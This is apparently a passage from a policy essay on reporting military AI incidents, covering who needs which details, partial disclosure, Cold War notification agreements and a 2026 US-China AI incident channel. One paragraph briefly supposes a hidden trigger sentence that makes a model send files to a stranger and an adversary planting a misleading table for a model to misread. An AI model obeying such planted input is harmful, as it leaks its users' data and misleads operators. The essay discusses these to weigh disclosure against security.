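| Adversaries | That an event they can see is not an attack | Within minutes | The cause and nearly everything else |
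| The public | What happened, who was hurt and whether any danger remains | At once if people are in danger, otherwise within months | The unit, the exact place and how to trigger the fault |

Warnings to other units should name the model version instead of the program that found the fault. A secret program could then warn everyone with the same version without revealing its own existence.

Allies may need a warning even if they don't own the software. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US tests showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. British aircrews flying near the batteries could have used that information, and the Army could have shared it without revealing the software's exact criteria.

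The investigator needs the most information, because everyone else on the list has to rely on a summary they can't check. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries. They found that people tend to trust bodies that can't punish them, such as NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The Pentagon has an even stronger motive to avoid such reports, since it chose the software and its own people were using it.

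Organizations don't always cooperate with an independent body. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US railroads, modeled on its aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. A military investigator would need a legal right to the logs, because a program office with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer them.

The public can usually wait longest and needs the least technical detail. But withholding a fact is different from giving a false one. The Pentagon could have kept secret the position of the bomb lost off the *Ticonderoga* without claiming it was 420 miles further from land than it was.

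### Ways to disclose part of a report

The House bill would give Congress unclassified totals, with an optional classified annex. Totals reveal very little to an enemy, and several years of them can show a trend. They would be no use to the pharmacists, because "one department-wide incident" doesn't identify which model to distrust. Members of Congress who read the annex would know more but couldn't discuss it publicly.

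A summary without the operational detail is much more useful to people at risk. For the loading plan, it could be two sentences: "This model sometimes reads the wrong column when a table crosses a page break. Check its numbers against the original." Wei and Heim describe similar layered systems, in which local bodies filter reports and pass on only the lessons that apply widely.

The Pentagon has named eight companies whose models it is putting on classified networks. Combined with that list, a summary that mentions both the army and the model would help an enemy work out what the army uses. The company that makes the model could instead publish the warning as an ordinary bug notice. Civilians would get the same protection, but nobody outside the government would know that the military had been involved, so the incident should still appear in the Pentagon's totals.

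Fixed dates for reviewing classification do more to expose embarrassing mistakes than to prevent harm. A 2009 executive order set automatic declassification at 25 years for most US records of lasting value, and Britain took 30 years to release its full report on the Windscale fire. Nobody will still be using an AI model after that long, so a first review 90 days after the incident, and another every year, would suit software better. The reviewer could keep renewing the secrecy, but would have to give a reason each time. It isn't safe to release the records automatically when a model is retired, because its successor may have the same fault.

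A reviewer outside the chain of command can check whether the totals are right and whether a summary left something out for security or for convenience. Scotland's information commissioner did this for the Coulport files, but the process took six years. That is far too slow for a fault that 200 people encounter every day.

An outside reviewer could also help prevent loopholes. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the decryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. If the people responsible for an AI failure can classify it themselves, they could easily use classification to avoid reporting in the same way.

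The stripped summary would help most with the loading plan, because it is the only one of these measures that reaches a pharmacist in time.

### What an adversary could learn

Critics of disclosure can reasonably argue that a list of AI failures would show an enemy where the systems are weak. The enemy would learn how to hide a launcher, as in the ambulance example, and which of its tricks had already worked.

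One reply is to separate hazards from weaknesses that someone can exploit. Wei and Heim note that people need to share safety hazards to learn from them, whereas sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks. The column error is mostly a hazard. If the fault were instead a hidden sentence that made the model send files to a stranger, publishing the sentence would help attackers far more than users, so only the people who could fix or block it should see it. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because an enemy who knew about the column error could plant a badly laid out table in a supplier's manual and hope the model misread it.

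Secrecy also protects less when the model is sold commercially, because an adversary can buy the civilian version and test it. But testing might turn up thousands of faults, and an official notice would show which one had caused trouble on a military network. Adversaries also can't buy software that only the military has, such as a model trained on secret drone footage, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

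Security researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish only after a fix is ready. This works less well for AI because, as Wei and Heim point out, developers can patch a security flaw, while AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from a model. If more training cuts a model's misreadings from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, it's unclear whether the fault is fixed. A rule against disclosure before a fix could therefore mean no disclosure at all, unless it sets a deadline after which users get the workaround whether or not the model has improved.

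The risk that adversaries could exploit a fault is a good reason to keep its trigger out of public reports, but not to keep the fault from the developer or other units. A warning to 100,000 Maven users about ambulances might leak, and the enemy might then paint red crosses on some launchers. But without the warning, the next operator may approve a strike on a real ambulance.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

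Some incidents are more dangerous if an adversary doesn't hear about them. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that one country might mistake for an attack by the other.

Article 2 of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 also requires notification when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems, if either could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, notifying the other side or asking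 it for information is optional. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two capitals.

The tests in Articles 2 and 3 closely resemble the older definition of Nucflash, so the flagword roughly marks the events that Washington would have to tell Moscow about. Most Broken Arrows wouldn't require notification. The agreement doesn't require either side to explain the cause, describe the weapon or say how many safeguards failed, which probably made it easier to accept.

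The two governments later added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchange messages about arms control. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that people at each end test the line every two hours and that the centers can also send messages no treaty requires. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have proved their worth but concede that it's hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the risk of war.

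The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent problem. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped into each other, and both navies' ships and aircraft had made threatening moves. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes the rules. Ships following the other side's vessels must keep a safe distance, and neither side may simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over the other's ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. The two navies share information about incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review what has happened.

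The annual meeting proved useful when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the Navy's chief considered postponing that year's meeting, but a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the meeting existed to deal with exactly such violations. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but skipped most of the social events.

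John Lehman, then the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them. The Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising the arrangement, but he cited specific changes on both sides. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that eventually signed agreements of this kind.

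### Extending notification to autonomous systems

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near a US Air Force drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. The drone was lost. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) notes that the fighter's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

If a drone opens fire by itself, the other side also has to decide whether its owner ordered the attack. CNAS (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that governments already face this question when human crews act without orders, but that autonomous systems could make it harder to answer. If the drone has lost its radio link, its owner may not know what it is doing and can't order it to stop. The report's ideas include rules of the road for autonomous systems, markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas that such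 systems may not enter.

A later CNAS report by Shugart (2024) recommends a way to signal that an uncrewed system is out of control. Ships that can't maneuver already signal this at night by showing two red lights, one above the other. A drone boat could do the same automatically, without waiting for its owner to find out. The signal might tempt an enemy to capture the boat, and a government could also fake it to disguise an attack as an accident. The report suggests that the United States could adopt such measures alone if China doesn't agree to them.

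In 2026 governments took up an idea from think tanks, that of notifying a rival about AI incidents. On 18 September CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. Four unnamed sources said an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

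Two days later, US and Chinese officials met in New York to prepare for a summit. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the talks covered the idea, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Neither government has publicly linked the proposal to the ship.

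After the summit, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcements didn't define either term.

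Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary published two days after the announcement, described the channel as still only a concept. It said the main dispute was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. The 1971 agreement had a similar weakness because each side had to judge for itself what "could create a risk" of war, but the risk from a possible nuclear detonation is much harder to dispute than the risk from a chatbot's mistake.

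The ship incident shows how hard it is to set the threshold. While the plan existed only inside the US military, China had nothing to misread, and telling China would mainly have embarrassed the US. If American helicopters had reached the ship before anyone found the error, the US would have needed to tell Beijing within minutes that the intelligence was wrong. A workable threshold might be whether the other side can see the event and could mistake it for a deliberate act.

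A short list of examples would leave less to argue about. The World Health Organization's rules work this way for a few diseases. Gomez and colleagues note that a government must report even a single case of smallpox. A US-Chinese list could start with an armed drone that has lost contact with its operators near the other side's forces, and a boarding or strike prompted by false AI-assisted intelligence. Neither government would have to name the model or explain what went wrong with it.
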